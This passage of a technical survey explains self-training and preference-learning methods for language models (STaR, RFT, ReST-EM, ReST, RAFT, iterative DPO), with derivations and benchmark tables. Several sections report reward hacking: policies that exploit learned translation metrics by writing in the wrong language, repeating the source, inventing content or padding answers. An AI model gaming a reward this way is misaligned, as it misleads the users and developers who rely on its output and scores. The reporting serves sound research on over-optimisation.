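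Researchers disagree somewhat about how risky rationalisation is. In preliminary experiments, Singh and colleagues found that it substantially increased the number of solutions with a right answer and wrong reasoning, so they instead drew more samples at a higher temperature. Zelikman and colleagues had also tried higher temperatures, 0.5 and 0.7, and blamed them for right answers from wrong reasoning. Their models performed worse than with plain STaR, and on arithmetic the written working became nonsensical. The results probably differ because GPT-J, which Zelikman and colleagues used, was much weaker than later models. When a model solves very few problems, lucky answers make up a large part of what passes the filter.

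### Many samples in a single round

Yuan, Yuan and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Relationship on Learning Mathematical Reasoning with Large Language Models*, dropped both the hint and the repetition. Their method, rejection-sampling fine-tuning (RFT), began with SFT on the human solutions in GSM8K. They then sampled 100 solutions to each training question from the resulting model at a temperature of 0.7, discarded those with a wrong answer or a wrong calculation, and kept one for each distinct list of equations. They added these to the human solutions and fine-tuned the pre-trained model on the whole set.

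| | LLaMA-7B | LLaMA-13B | LLaMA-33B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K accuracy after SFT (%) | 35.9 | 43.0 | 54.6 |
| GSM8K accuracy after RFT (%) | 41.7 | 49.1 | 54.5 |
| Correct solutions per 100 samples | 53.3 | 62.5 | 88.7 |
| Distinct solutions per question | 5.25 | 5.26 | 2.78 |

The largest model, at 33B, produced the most correct solutions but gained nothing from them. Yuan and colleagues attribute this to overfitting during SFT, which they say left the model mostly repeating one solution to each training question. The number of distinct solutions predicted the gain better than the number of correct ones. Training on all the correct samples, without deduplication, gave about the same results and took much longer. Even the count of distinct solutions overstates their variety, since it treats 3 + 4 and 4 + 3 as different.

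Drawing 100 samples per question instead of one raised the 7B model's distinct solutions per question only from 1.17 to 5.25. Pooling samples from four different models with 7 or 13 billion parameters gave 12.84, and training on that pool took LLaMA-7B to 49.3%. A pool that also included the 33B model's own samples raised LLaMA-33B to 57.9%, so solutions from weaker models helped a stronger one where its own had not. Training on other models' solutions is no longer pure self-training. Even the pool of smaller models' solutions did not improve LLaMA-65B over SFT.

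### ReST-EM as expectation-maximisation

Singh and colleagues again used several rounds. They derived the loop in their method, ReST-EM, from expectation-maximisation (EM), a classical statistical procedure for fitting models with unobserved variables. Here the unobserved variable is the solution, since the dataset contains only the question and a way to check solutions.

The aim is to raise the log-probability of success on each problem. With a right/wrong reward, this is the logarithm of the solve rate $p_\theta(x)$. Summing over all possible responses is infeasible, so the derivation introduces an auxiliary distribution $q$ over responses and uses Jensen's inequality, by which the logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms:

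$$\ln p_\theta(x) = \ln \mathbb{E}_{y \sim q}\left[\frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)\, r(x,y)}{q(y \mid x)}\right] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim q}\big[\ln r(x,y)\big] - \mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, \pi_\theta) \;=:\; L(\theta, q).$$

EM raises the lower bound $L$ in two alternating steps.

The generate step, or E-step, holds the policy fixed at its current weights $\theta_t$ and finds the $q$ that maximises the bound. The gap between $\ln p_{\theta_t}(x)$ and the bound is $\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, q^*)$, where $q^*$ is the filtered distribution of the previous section, the policy conditioned on being correct. The gap is zero when $q = q^*$, so the best $q$ weights the policy's samples by their reward. For a right/wrong reward, this means sampling solutions and keeping the correct ones.

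The improve step, or M-step, holds $q$ fixed and changes the policy. Only the KL term depends on $\theta$, and minimising it amounts to maximising

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim q^*}\big[\ln \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big] = \frac{1}{p_{\theta_t}(x)}\, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\theta_t}}\big[r(x,y) \ln \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big].$$

This is a reward-weighted log-likelihood, so the improve step is SFT on the samples that passed.

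After the generate step, the bound equals the true log-probability, and the improve step cannot lower the bound, so the average log-probability of success never falls from one round to the next. This guarantee assumes unlimited samples and a training step that actually maximises the objective, and it covers only the training problems.

The training objective that Singh and colleagues use also departs from the theory by omitting the factor $1/p_{\theta_t}(x)$, so training follows the gradient of $p$ instead of $\log p$. This reduces the weight of hard problems, and the cap on solutions per problem restores part of it.

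*BRiTE* (2025) connects STaR, RFT, RAFT and both versions of ReST to rejection-sampling EM, a variant of EM that uses filtered samples in place of a distribution too complex to compute. In these terms, STaR estimates the generate step from a single greedy sample, and RFT stops after one round.

### ReST-EM on PaLM 2

Singh and colleagues trained versions of Google's PaLM 2 on two datasets. MATH has 7,500 competition problems for training, and a program checks the final answer against the key. The introductory part of APPS has 2,342 programming problems with test cases. In each round the model generated 32 solutions per MATH problem or 64 per APPS problem, at a temperature of 0.7. They kept at most 10 correct solutions per problem on both datasets. Like STaR, ReST-EM starts each round of fine-tuning from the base model.

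Test accuracy on MATH rose by 5.94 points for the small PaLM 2-S and 6.34 for the large PaLM 2-L. On APPS, it rose by 5.6 points for PaLM 2-S\*, a small model specialised in code, and 6.4 for PaLM 2-L. Singh and colleagues infer from this that bigger models gain more, unlike in RFT. With only two model sizes per benchmark and differences below one point, the safer conclusion is that the gain did not shrink with model size. The results probably differ from RFT's because PaLM 2 had not first been fine-tuned on human solutions to the same questions, so its samples were still varied.

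That advantage shrinks in later rounds. On MATH, most of the improvement came in the first round. On APPS, the second round lowered scores on both the test set and HumanEval, a separate set of programming problems. Accuracy on the training problems kept rising. Singh and colleagues suspect overfitting, which is more likely on APPS because it has about a third as many problems as MATH. From the second round on, the policy writes solutions to problems whose solutions it has already trained on, as LLaMA-33B did from the start.

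To test whether several rounds work better than one large round, Singh and colleagues drew three times as many solutions per MATH problem from the base model and trained once. PaLM 2-L reached 40.3%, compared with 41% after two ordinary rounds and 41.9% after three. The better policy in later rounds therefore seems to produce better training data. But three rounds beat the single large round by only 1.6 points, and the runs were too expensive to repeat. In another of their experiments, accuracy dropped slightly when the number of training questions rose from 2,000 to 4,000, which they attributed to variation between runs.

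**Comparison with human solutions at equal dataset size.** A plain comparison with human data isn't quite fair, because ReST-EM can supply up to 10 solutions per problem where the dataset has one. To equalise the amount of data, Singh and colleagues took the roughly 5,000 MATH questions for which the model had found at least one correct solution. They trained one model on the human solution to each question and another on one randomly chosen model solution. The model-written solutions still gave better test accuracy. Their explanation is that these solutions are closer to what the model would write anyway. This can't be the full explanation, because PaLM 2-S did better when trained on solutions from PaLM 2-L than on its own. They attribute that result to the larger model having solved more questions.

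Pass@k is the probability that at least one of $k$ samples is correct. If a model raised its single-sample accuracy only by producing less varied samples, its pass@k would fall at large $k$. PaLM 2-L fine-tuned with ReST-EM beat the base model at every $k$ that Singh and colleagues tested, with the largest gap at $k = 1$. Its majority-vote accuracy on MATH with 64 samples also rose, from 44.02% to 48.82%.

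ReST-EM restarts from the base model each round, whereas the original ReST continues from the previous round's weights. The two variants performed about equally well on APPS, but the restarted one did substantially better on HumanEval. Restarting seems to protect abilities outside the training set without hurting performance on the training task. Singh and colleagues also found no major loss on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of 23 varied reasoning tasks.

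### Searching for solutions instead of sampling them

A filter on final answers treats all solutions that reach the correct answer alike, including those with a useless or wrong step in the middle. In *ReST-MCTS*, Zhang, Zhoubian and colleagues (2024) replaced independent sampling with tree search. The policy extends partial solutions one step at a time, and a separate value model directs the search by estimating how promising each partial solution is.

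Nobody labels the steps by hand. A step counts as correct if some branch below it in the tree reaches the known answer. The target value $v_k$ of a partial solution then starts at 0 and changes with each step $k$:

$$v_k = \max\left(v_{k-1} \pm \frac{1 - v_{k-1}}{m_k + 1},\; 0\right),$$

with a plus sign for a correct step and a minus sign for a wrong one. Here $m_k$ is the number of steps still needed to reach the answer. In a three-step solution, the value rises from 0 to 1/3, 2/3 and finally 1. If the second step is wrong, two steps are still missing, and the value falls from 1/3 to 1/9. The policy trains on the correct solutions, while the value model also learns from branches that failed.

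Zhang and colleagues ran two rounds of their method on three models and compared the results with ReST-EM. Their method's average score over MATH and two sets of exam questions was higher each time, for instance 29.0% against 26.8% on LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct. The individual results are less convincing. On MATH alone, the scores for that model were closer, at 34.3% and 33.5%. A Mistral model that had already been trained on maths data rose from 29.3% to 31.1% in the first round of tree search, then dropped to 24.4% in the second. Their version of ReST-EM also continued from the previous round's model, without the restart that Singh and colleagues had found useful.

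The same experiment shows that gains measured from a zero-shot baseline, where the prompt has no worked examples, can be misleading. LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct rose from 20.8% to 30.8% on MATH in its first round of ReST-EM, but the model before ReST-EM training reached 30.0% with a few worked examples in the prompt.

### What discarding failures costs

With tree search, as with STaR, RFT and ReST-EM, the policy still learns only from successes, whereas policy-gradient methods also lower the probability of wrong responses. *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning* compared the two approaches on about 860,000 maths problems, drawing four responses to each of 1,024 problems per iteration. Such small batches make sampling nearly online, so the experiment isolates the effect of dropping failures but provides little evidence about long rounds. The table gives average accuracy on three maths benchmarks.

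| Algorithm | Treatment of wrong responses | Qwen2.5-Math-7B (%) | LLaMA-3.2-3B (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | – | 23.6 | 13.1 |
| RAFT | Discards them | 52.3 | 25.9 |
| RAFT++ | Discards them | 56.1 | 27.6 |
| Iterative DPO | Pairs them with correct ones | 48.8 | – |
| Reinforce | Lowers their probability | 53.9 | 24.2 |
| PPO | Lowers their probability | 52.5 | 26.9 |
| GRPO | Lowers it, except where all responses fail | 56.3 | 28.4 |

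Reinforce, the simplest policy gradient method, multiplies the gradient of each response's log-probability by a reward of +1 or −1. RAFT++ adds two techniques from PPO to RAFT. It corrects for samples from a slightly outdated policy and clips the update when a token's probability has moved too far. With these additions, training on correct responses alone came within 0.2 points of GRPO on one model and 0.8 points on the other.

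Discarding failures doesn't bias the first update after sampling. Probabilities sum to 1, so the expected value of $\nabla \log \pi(y \mid x)$ over the policy's own samples is zero, and subtracting a constant from every reward leaves the expected gradient unchanged. Rewards of +1 and −1 therefore give an expected gradient in the same direction as rewards of 1 and 0, but twice as large. The algorithms differ in the noise from a finite sample and in how they behave over many updates.

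On a problem that the policy never solves, for example, the expected gradient of Reinforce is zero, but the gradient from any four samples still changes the model's parameters. This noise probably explains why GRPO's main benefit came from filtering out such prompts. The filtering is automatic, because GRPO measures each reward against the mean for its prompt. If all four responses are wrong, every response gets a weight of zero. If one of the four is correct, it gets a weight of 1.73 and the wrong ones get −0.58 each.

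The main drawback of positive-only training appears later in training. RAFT++ learned faster than GRPO at first, but slowed markedly after about 100 iterations and ended up behind. Its entropy, a measure of how widely the policy spreads its probability, had fallen much more quickly. A policy with low entropy keeps generating the same solutions, so it stops finding new ones to learn from. This problem can be partly reduced without adding failures to the training data. Raising the upper clipping limit on the LLaMA model, which let improbable tokens gain more probability in one step, kept entropy higher and improved late performance.

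A failed attempt also shows which mistake the policy tends to make. Training on pairs of right and wrong solutions is meant to use this information, and STaR later served as a baseline for that approach. When successes are rare, most of the sampling effort goes into attempts from which the model learns nothing, and this loss is harder to recover.

*ReST-RL* (Zhoubian, Zhang and Tang, 2025) addresses this loss by changing where the attempts begin. In each round, the policy writes several programs for every coding problem, and each program's reward is the share of test cases it passes. The method drops problems on which all programs score about the same. If the best program for a remaining problem scores above a threshold, the method adds its first few lines to the prompt as a new starting point. It is most likely to choose a short opening, so that most of the program remains to be written.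 The policy then trains with GRPO on a mixture of the original prompts and these extended ones.

The idea resembles rationalisation, in that providing part of the solution makes a hard problem easier. But here the policy generated that part itself, and it stays in the prompt during training. The policy learns only from what it writes afterwards, so it never has to imitate text that it could not have produced.

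Two rounds of training raised Qwen3-8B's average accuracy on six coding benchmarks from 50.3% to 65.5%. Plain GRPO reached 59.0%, and ReST-EM with DPO in place of SFT reached 52.6%. In a shorter controlled run on 500 APPS problems, GRPO scored 18.0%. Filtering the problems raised this to 19.3%, adding the half-finished programs instead raised it to 19.0%, and doing both raised it to 20.7%. Differences of about one point on 500 problems could be chance. The advantage over GRPO across four models is better evidence, although Zhoubian and colleagues used one learning rate for every method, which may not have suited them all equally.

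Even including the extra sampling, 10,000 training steps took fewer GPU-hours than GRPO in their test with Llama-3-8B (1,752 compared with 2,080). A problem on which every program fails every test still provides no starting point, so it drops out of training, as it would in STaR without the hint.

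## Filtering with a learned reward model: ReST in machine translation

Most sentences have many good translations, so a program cannot mark a translation right or wrong by comparing it with an answer key. ReST instead scores translations with a reward model trained on human ratings. Gulcehre and colleagues tested ReST on translation partly because good reward models for it already existed. Filtering with a learned reward model allows the loop to be used on many more tasks, but the reward model also makes errors, and retraining can spread them.

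### Grow and Improve

ReST starts from a policy trained with SFT on human translations and has two nested loops. In the outer loop, called Grow, the current policy generates many translations of each source sentence, and the reward model scores them. In the inner loop, called Improve, the developers fine-tune the policy on the samples that score above a threshold, then raise the threshold and fine-tune again on the stored samples that still pass. The policy from the last Improve step generates the samples for the next Grow step.

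On a reward scale from 0 to 1, the thresholds were 0.7, 0.8, 0.9, 0.95 and 0.99, and runs with fewer Improve steps skipped the lowest ones. The first threshold has to be higher than the average reward in the dataset. The samples above it then have a higher average reward than the whole set, so a policy that imitates them well should earn a higher reward than the policy that generated them. Language models quickly overfit to the small datasets that remain at high thresholds, so each Improve step fine-tunes the previous policy at a lower learning rate.

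Reusing the samples saves compute. For IWSLT 2014, a German–English dataset, one Grow step drew 100 translations per sentence, about 16 million in total. Gulcehre and colleagues also tried a separate threshold for each sentence, based on percentiles of its own samples, to keep hard sentences in the training set. The results were much the same, and gains tapered off above the 90th percentile.

The human translations stay in the training mixture throughout. If a share $\lambda$ of the data comes from the policy with weights $\theta'$ that wrote the samples, and the rest from the distribution of human translations $p$, an Improve step minimises

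$$J(\theta) = -\mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\theta'}}\big[F_\tau(x,y) \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big] + (1-\lambda)\, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p}\big[F_\tau(x,y) \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big]\Big],$$

where $F_\tau$ is 1 if the reward exceeds the threshold $\tau$ and 0 otherwise. The second term keeps the policy from drifting too far from human text, which could end in collapse. But human translations also have to pass the threshold, so this anchor may become weaker in the later Improve steps.

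### BLEU and Metric X

BLEU, a much older measure of translation quality, needs no trained model. It calculates the proportions of one-, two-, three- and four-word sequences in a translation that also occur in a human reference translation, takes the geometric mean of the four proportions, and penalises output shorter than the reference. Scores run from 0 to 100. A good translation gets a low score if it uses different words from the reference.

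Metric X, the reward model in ReST, is a neural network trained on human judgements of translations. Gulcehre and colleagues used a version that reads only the source sentence and the candidate translation. A version that also reads a reference would favour translations resembling it, even where the reference is wrong or incomplete. Without a reference, a candidate can score higher than the human translation, but the score is also easier to game. When the team tested the reward model on deliberately shuffled or repeated sentences, they found that repeating a sentence sometimes raised its reward, regardless of the translation's quality.

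### Rewards on IWSLT 2014

The table gives average rewards on held-out sentences, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Training | Average reward |
|---|---|
| SFT on human translations | 70.9 |
| ReST, one Grow step, no filtering | 71.9 |
| ReST, one Grow step, four Improve steps | 77.8 |
| ReST, two Grow steps, three Improve steps | 83.1 |
| Online RL (PPO) | 71.6 |

Adding the policy's own samples without a filter raised the reward by only one point, so nearly all of the gain in the first round came from filtering. PPO did no better than unfiltered training, although it drew 24 million distinct samples, compared with 16 million for one Grow step. PPO's BLEU score fell by nearly 8 points, while ReST's did not change. Gulcehre and colleagues say the drop may be a sign of reward hacking.

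However, a drop in BLEU does not prove that translations are worse. *Reward Optimization for Neural Machine Translation with Learned Metrics* (2021) describes models trained to maximise BLEURT, another learned metric. On Japanese–English, BLEU fell from 28.81 to 20.75, a drop of about the same size. Yet human raters found that the BLEURT-trained models left out less of the source's meaning than the baseline in all four language pairs, though overall accuracy of meaning improved unevenly.

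As with RAFT, the rise in reward does not prove that the output is better, because the same reward model selected the training data. Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues (2025) studied this overlap between training and evaluation in *Adding Chocolate to MINT* and found that a metric's scores correlate less well with human judgement once developers use it to tune a system. Evaluating with a different but related metric did not solve the problem, because its scores were distorted too.

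### What human raters preferred

Human ratings are therefore the most important evidence about ReST. Raters saw a source sentence with two translations, one from the SFT baseline and one from a ReST variant, and scored each translation from 0 to 6. Every ReST variant beat the baseline by a clear margin, so the loop improved the translations.

But the human raters ranked the variants differently from the reward model. They gave the highest scores after one Grow step, although a second raised the reward on IWSLT by another 5.3 points, almost as much as all the filtering in the first step had. They also ranked the loss functions differently. Plain SFT on the filtered samples gave the highest rewards, but a more elaborate loss that penalises distance from the original policy did well with the raters. Gulcehre and colleagues attribute its success to less overfitting to the reward model.

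They also compared human scores with rewards for individual translations. Rewards varied much more among translations that people rated 3 or lower than among better ones, probably because the reward model's training data consisted mostly of good translations. As a result, some bad translations get high rewards and pass the filter.

After three Improve steps, the highest-scoring of 200 translations sampled at inference received the maximum possible reward, above that of the human references. These translations seem unlikely to have been flawless, so the result probably shows another limit of the reward model, which could no longer distinguish between good translations at the top of its scale.

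### Over-optimisation of an imperfect proxy

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how real quality changes as a policy is optimised against a learned reward. Human labels would have been too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people and treated its score as the true reward. They trained smaller proxy reward models on 100,000 pairs of responses labelled by the larger model, then optimised policies against the proxies.

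The proxy's score kept rising, while the true reward rose at first and then fell. With $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the initial one, two formulas describe the true reward well:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d).$$

The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ differ between the two methods and depend on the reward model. Setting the derivatives to zero gives a peak at $d = \alpha/(2\beta)$ for best-of-$n$ selection and at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$ for RL. Optimising past the peak does harm. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$n$ formula using data up to $n = 1{,}000$, and it then correctly predicted results up to $n = 60{,}000$.

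They explain the shape of the curve by two kinds of error, one of which is ordinary noise. Suppose the proxy's score is the true quality plus independent noise, where both are normally distributed and the noise has a quarter of the quality's variance. A response that scores one point above average is then, on average, only 0.8 points better than average. Noise inflates the measured gain, but under these assumptions a higher score still means higher expected quality, so noise alone cannot explain the fall.

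The fall probably comes mostly from the other kind of error, which appears when the policy's outputs move away from the text the proxy was trained on. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the proxy may keep rewarding extra length even where it no longer helps.

Gulcehre and colleagues give the same explanation for their mismatch, and the structure of ReST makes it plausible. If one sample in ten passes the filter, the distribution of kept samples has a KL divergence of $\ln 10$, or about 2.3, from the policy. A second Grow step samples from a policy that has already moved in that direction, and the same reward model filters the new samples. Gao and colleagues did not test a loop like this, though, so their formulas cannot predict at which Grow step quality should peak.

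### The same failure in later translation systems

He, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Machine Translation with Human Feedback*, found over-optimisation with RAFT, which differs from ReST mainly in keeping only the best translation of each sentence. Their reward models also scored translations without a reference translation. In three of four settings with one of these models, the reward rose while BLEURT, their independent check, eventually fell.

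One example is a Chinese heading about the rules for drinking Red Label whisky. A correct English translation got a reward of 2.84. A version that added five invented rules, such as never drinking alone, got 5.60, and a translation into German got 4.58. Such errors were rare early in training, but because the filter favoured them, they could multiply in later rounds. In the worst case, a model for low-resource language pairs, average BLEURT fell from 59.4 to 41.4, largely because the model wrote in the wrong language. COMET, a metric related to the reward model, still rose from 71.2 to 73.6.

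He et al. recovered much of the lost quality with a simple rule that excluded any translation in the wrong language or with an implausible length relative to the source. BLEURT in the same setting rose to 65.9. The rule catches only the kinds of errors it lists, and it misses invented content of normal length.

Newer versions of MetricX still have similar gaps. *Mending the Holes* (Liu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) reports that MetricX-24, on a scale from −25 to 0 where 0 is best, gave −2.36 to a Korean translation of an English sentence that should have been translated into Chinese, and −3.08 to an English paraphrase. Online RL against such metrics led some models to repeat the source sentence instead of translating it. Liu and colleagues added two checks to the reward, for the output language and for whether the words of the source and the translation correspond.

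Developers can also combine several reward models, so that a translation has to score well on more than one. The *TranslateGemma Technical Report* (2026) describes RL with several reward models, including a general-purpose one, one trained on annotated translation errors, and MetricX-24. This should make a flaw in any one model harder to exploit, but models trained on similar human ratings may well share some flaws.

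### Retraining the reward model between rounds

Gulcehre and colleagues propose a more general remedy, in which people would rate some of the new samples after a Grow step and the reward model would be fine-tuned on these ratings before the next one. The reward model would then have been trained on the kind of text that the current policy generates. They consider this essential when a task needs several Grow steps, but leave it to future work.

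The formula for RL gives a rough prediction of the benefit. Gao and colleagues assume that $\alpha$ and $\beta$ stay the same after each retraining and that the distances covered in successive rounds add up. Dividing a total distance $d$ into $k$ equal rounds then gives

$$k \cdot \frac{d}{k}\left(\alpha - \beta \log \frac{d}{k}\right) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d) + \beta d \log k.$$

The last term, the gain from retraining, grows more slowly with each round. The second round adds $0.69\,\beta d$, the third $0.41\,\beta d$ and the fourth $0.29\,\beta d$. The losses from ordinary noise, which lower $\alpha$, remain.

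Collecting more ratings at the start would be simpler, but the returns are poor. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derived a limit for a simplified model in which the true rewards of responses are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation $\sigma$. A dataset of $M$ comparisons covers at most $2M$ responses, and the best of $2M$ normal draws lies only about $\sigma\sqrt{2 \ln(2M)}$ above the mean. No reward model fitted to the comparisons can therefore support a gain much larger than that. A separate limit of $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$ applies to the gain of a policy at KL divergence $K$. The KL divergence worth reaching thus grows only with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, and going further risks over-optimisation.

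Aouad and colleagues ran an experiment like Gao's with newer models, using a 70-billion-parameter reward model to supply the true rewards and varying the number of comparisons, $M$, from 600 to 300,000. For their smallest proxy, the peak true reward closely followed $\sqrt{\log M}$, with an $R^2$ of 0.992. A fit to $\log M$ was almost as good, at 0.990, but a fit proportional to $M$ was poor, at 0.571. Increasing $M$ 500-fold, from 600 to 300,000, raises $\sqrt{\log M}$ by only 40%. They chose all the pairs in advance, so the result does not apply directly to ratings of fresh samples.

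The closest test of the remedy is Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi's *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025). In each of four rounds, they collected new comparisons of the current policy's responses to 1,000 instructions, retrained the reward model and optimised the policy against it. They used PPO instead of ReST's filter, a policy with only 410 million parameters, and a larger reward model in place of human raters. Meta had already retrained its reward model on fresh human comparisons for Llama 2, but so much else changed between successive versions that the effect of this step is hard to isolate.

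Retraining helped considerably. In the first round, the true reward fell below zero once the KL divergence passed about 200, but in the fourth round it stayed positive even at high divergences. The reward improved even when the reward model was trained only on the newest comparisons, so the benefit did not come merely from having more data. Pooling the comparisons from all rounds worked even better. The gains levelled off after about three rounds, which roughly fits the logarithmic prediction. Some over-optimisation remained after the fourth round.

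The starting policy also mattered. Wolf and colleagues got the most reliable results by returning to the original SFT policy in every round, much as ReST-EM returns to the base model. When they continued from the latest policy, as ReST does, it over-optimised early and did not recover. Its average true reward never rose above zero in the third and fourth rounds, even though the reward model had improved. Refreshing the reward model may therefore not be enough for ReST if the policy has already learned to exploit the old one.

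## Ranking pairs with a reward model: iterative DPO

ReST and RAFT use a reward model's scores to select good responses and discard the rest. Iterative DPO also keeps a poor response to each prompt and trains the policy on the contrast. It addresses a weakness of ordinary DPO, which trains on a fixed set of preference pairs.

### Why a fixed set of pairs goes stale

The responses in a fixed dataset of pairs come from the SFT model or from other models. During DPO training, the policy diverges from the models that wrote them. It soon stops producing the kind of response that the dataset rejects, so making such responses even less probable has little effect on its output. It may also start making new mistakes that no pair covers.

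Xiong, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback*, analysed this problem using the RLHF objective $J(\pi)$, the expected reward minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence from the reference model. Training never sees the true reward $r$, only an estimate $\hat r$ inferred from the pairs, which DPO fits implicitly. If $\pi^*$ is the best policy for $r$ and $\hat\pi$ the best policy for $\hat r$, the loss from using the estimate is

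$$J(\pi^*) - J(\hat\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[r - \hat r] + \mathbb{E}_{\hat\pi}[\hat r - r] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi^* \,\|\, \hat\pi).$$

The first term is large if the estimate $\hat r$ undervalues the responses the ideal policy would write, and the second is large if it overvalues the responses the trained policy writes. When the dataset is fixed, $\hat r$ is accurate only for responses similar to those in the dataset, and the trained policy's responses can become very different from them. Xiong and colleagues cite an RLHF run at Anthropic in which the KL divergence from the initial model exceeded 25. A typical response from that policy was about $e^{25}$, or 70 billion, times as probable as before training.

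Fresh pairs reduce the second term directly, because the trained policy wrote them. As the policy improves, the responses in these pairs also come closer to those in the first term. Xiong and colleagues proved that if the reward is a linear function of $d$ features, then $d$ rounds and $d^2/\varepsilon^2$ comparisons, up to constants and logarithmic factors, are enough to come within $\varepsilon$ of the best policy. The proof requires a second sampling policy that favours responses for which the reward estimate is most uncertain. This uncertainty has no exact formula for a neural network, so practical versions use heuristics, such as pairing the best and worst of several samples.

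### The procedure on one prompt

A round of iterative DPO usually has five steps.

1. The current policy writes $N$ responses to each prompt.
2. A reward model scores them.
3. The highest-scoring response becomes the chosen one and the lowest-scoring the rejected one. The developers discard the others.
4. They train the policy with the DPO loss on the new pairs, often together with pairs from earlier rounds.
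5. The trained policy writes the responses for the next round. In some versions it also becomes the new reference model.

In this invented example, the prompt asks how to get red wine out of a cotton shirt, and $N$ is 4.

| Response | Content | Tokens | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Blot, rinse in cold water, soak in detergent, then wash | 90 | 2.1 |
| B | The same advice, with a long introduction and several general reminders | 240 | 2.6 |
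| C | "Blot it and put it in the wash." | 15 | 0.9 |
| D | Iron the shirt first, which sets the stain | 80 | −0.4 |

The procedure selects B over D. Training on this pair mostly pushes the policy toward correct advice, but also toward padding, because B is three times as long as D.

After this step, the scores themselves no longer matter. With $\Delta = \log\rho(y_w) - \log\rho(y_l)$ for the difference inside the DPO loss, a training step moves the weights along

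$$\beta\,\sigma(-\beta\Delta)\,\nabla\Delta.$$

If the policy starts out equal to the reference model, $\Delta$ is zero and every pair has the same weight, $\beta/2$. Pairing B with A, half a point apart, would count as much as pairing B with D, three points apart. Developers can therefore use the size of the score difference only when choosing pairs.

### The first experiments

Xu, Lee and colleagues (2023) proposed iterative DPO in *Some things are more CRINGE than others*, a paper mainly about another loss, Pairwise Cringe. This loss has no reference model and, like SFT, raises the probability of the chosen response. For each token of the rejected response, it samples an alternative from the model's five most probable other tokens and pushes the rejected token's score below the alternative's. The update fades out once the chosen response is much more probable than the rejected one.

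The first round took LLaMA-7B, fine-tuned on 10,000 demonstrations (the SFT model), and trained it on 10,000 human preference pairs from the AlpacaFarm benchmark. The resulting model wrote four responses to each of 20,000 further prompts, and a reward model picked the best and worst as a new pair. The second round started again from the SFT model and trained it on the human pairs and the new ones together. A language model compared the results with those of an older OpenAI model, Davinci-003, on 805 prompts. The second round raised the win rate from 50.2% to 53.6% with DPO and from 52.0% to 54.7% with Pairwise Cringe. PPO reached 48.5%. The DPO and Pairwise Cringe figures are averages of three runs. However, the second round also had many more prompts and pairs than the first, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the gain came from sampling the newer policy.

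Xiong and colleagues compared offline and iterative DPO using the same number of labels. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model on requests for helpful advice, using the reward model UltraRM-13B in place of human raters. Offline DPO used 77,000 pairs of responses from the initial model. Iterative DPO started with 25,000 of these pairs and collected 52,000 new ones over three rounds, each pairing a response from the current policy with one from the initial model.

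| Method | Reward, same kind of prompts | Reward, other prompts |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 0.27 | −0.21 |
| Offline DPO | 2.15 | 1.71 |
| Multi-step RSO | 2.59 | 2.41 |
| Iterative DPO | 2.67 | 2.46 |

The iterative model also beat the offline one when GPT-4 judged their responses to 100 prompts, with 42 wins, 13 losses and 45 ties. The offline baseline was strong because Xiong and colleagues used UltraRM-13B to pick its best checkpoint.

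The result for multi-step RSO suggests that the benefit depends more on new samples than on new judgements. RSO (rejection sampling optimisation) first trains a reward model on the offline pairs. It then uses textbook rejection sampling to draw responses from the distribution that is optimal for this reward, and runs DPO on them. If the best response scores one point above a typical one and $\beta$ is 0.1, only about one in 22,000 samples ($e^{-10}$) passes. Xiong and colleagues therefore approached the target through a series of intermediate distributions. In this example, 11 steps would raise the acceptance rate to 40% per step.

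Multi-step RSO gained 0.44 points over offline DPO without any further labels from UltraRM-13B, while iterative DPO gained 0.52. The two methods also differ in other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the extra labels. Xiong and colleagues suspect that a reward model generalises better than a policy trained on the same pairs, because judging a response is simpler than writing one. They still prefer fresh human feedback, because a policy can over-optimise against a reward model.

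### An open recipe

Dong, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF Workflow*, turned these ideas into a reproducible recipe. They fine-tuned the pre-trained LLaMA-3-8B themselves and trained a reward model on open preference datasets. In each of three rounds, the policy generated 8 or 16 responses (the paper gives both numbers) to each of 20,000 new prompts. For variety, they sampled half of the responses at a temperature of 1.0 and half at 0.7. They then paired the best response to each prompt with the worst, dropped pairs of identical responses, and ran DPO for two epochs on the pairs from all rounds so far, with $\beta = 0.1$.

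| Benchmark | SFT | Offline DPO | Iterative DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled (%) | 10.2 | 22.5 | 31.3 |
| Arena-Hard | 5.6 | 22.4 | 29.1 |
| GSM8K, school maths (%) | 74.2 | 79.8 | 80.7 |
| HumanEval, programming (%) | 65.2 | 63.4 | 64.6 |

AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard both use a language model as the judge. On AlpacaEval 2, GPT-4 compares a model's responses with its own, and the length-controlled version corrects for GPT-4's preference for longer responses. Meta's instruction-tuned LLaMA-3-8B scored 22.9% on the length-controlled version. Repeating the rounds mainly improved chat scores and barely changed maths and programming scores. Dong and colleagues interpret this as the policy making better use of abilities from earlier training, which is plausible given how few prompts they used.

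The chat scores are not fully reliable either. Other versions of the model reached 44.84% on AlpacaEval 2 but did significantly worse on the academic benchmarks. Dong and colleagues presented the version in the table after having people evaluate responses to some randomly chosen prompts.

### Which responses to pair

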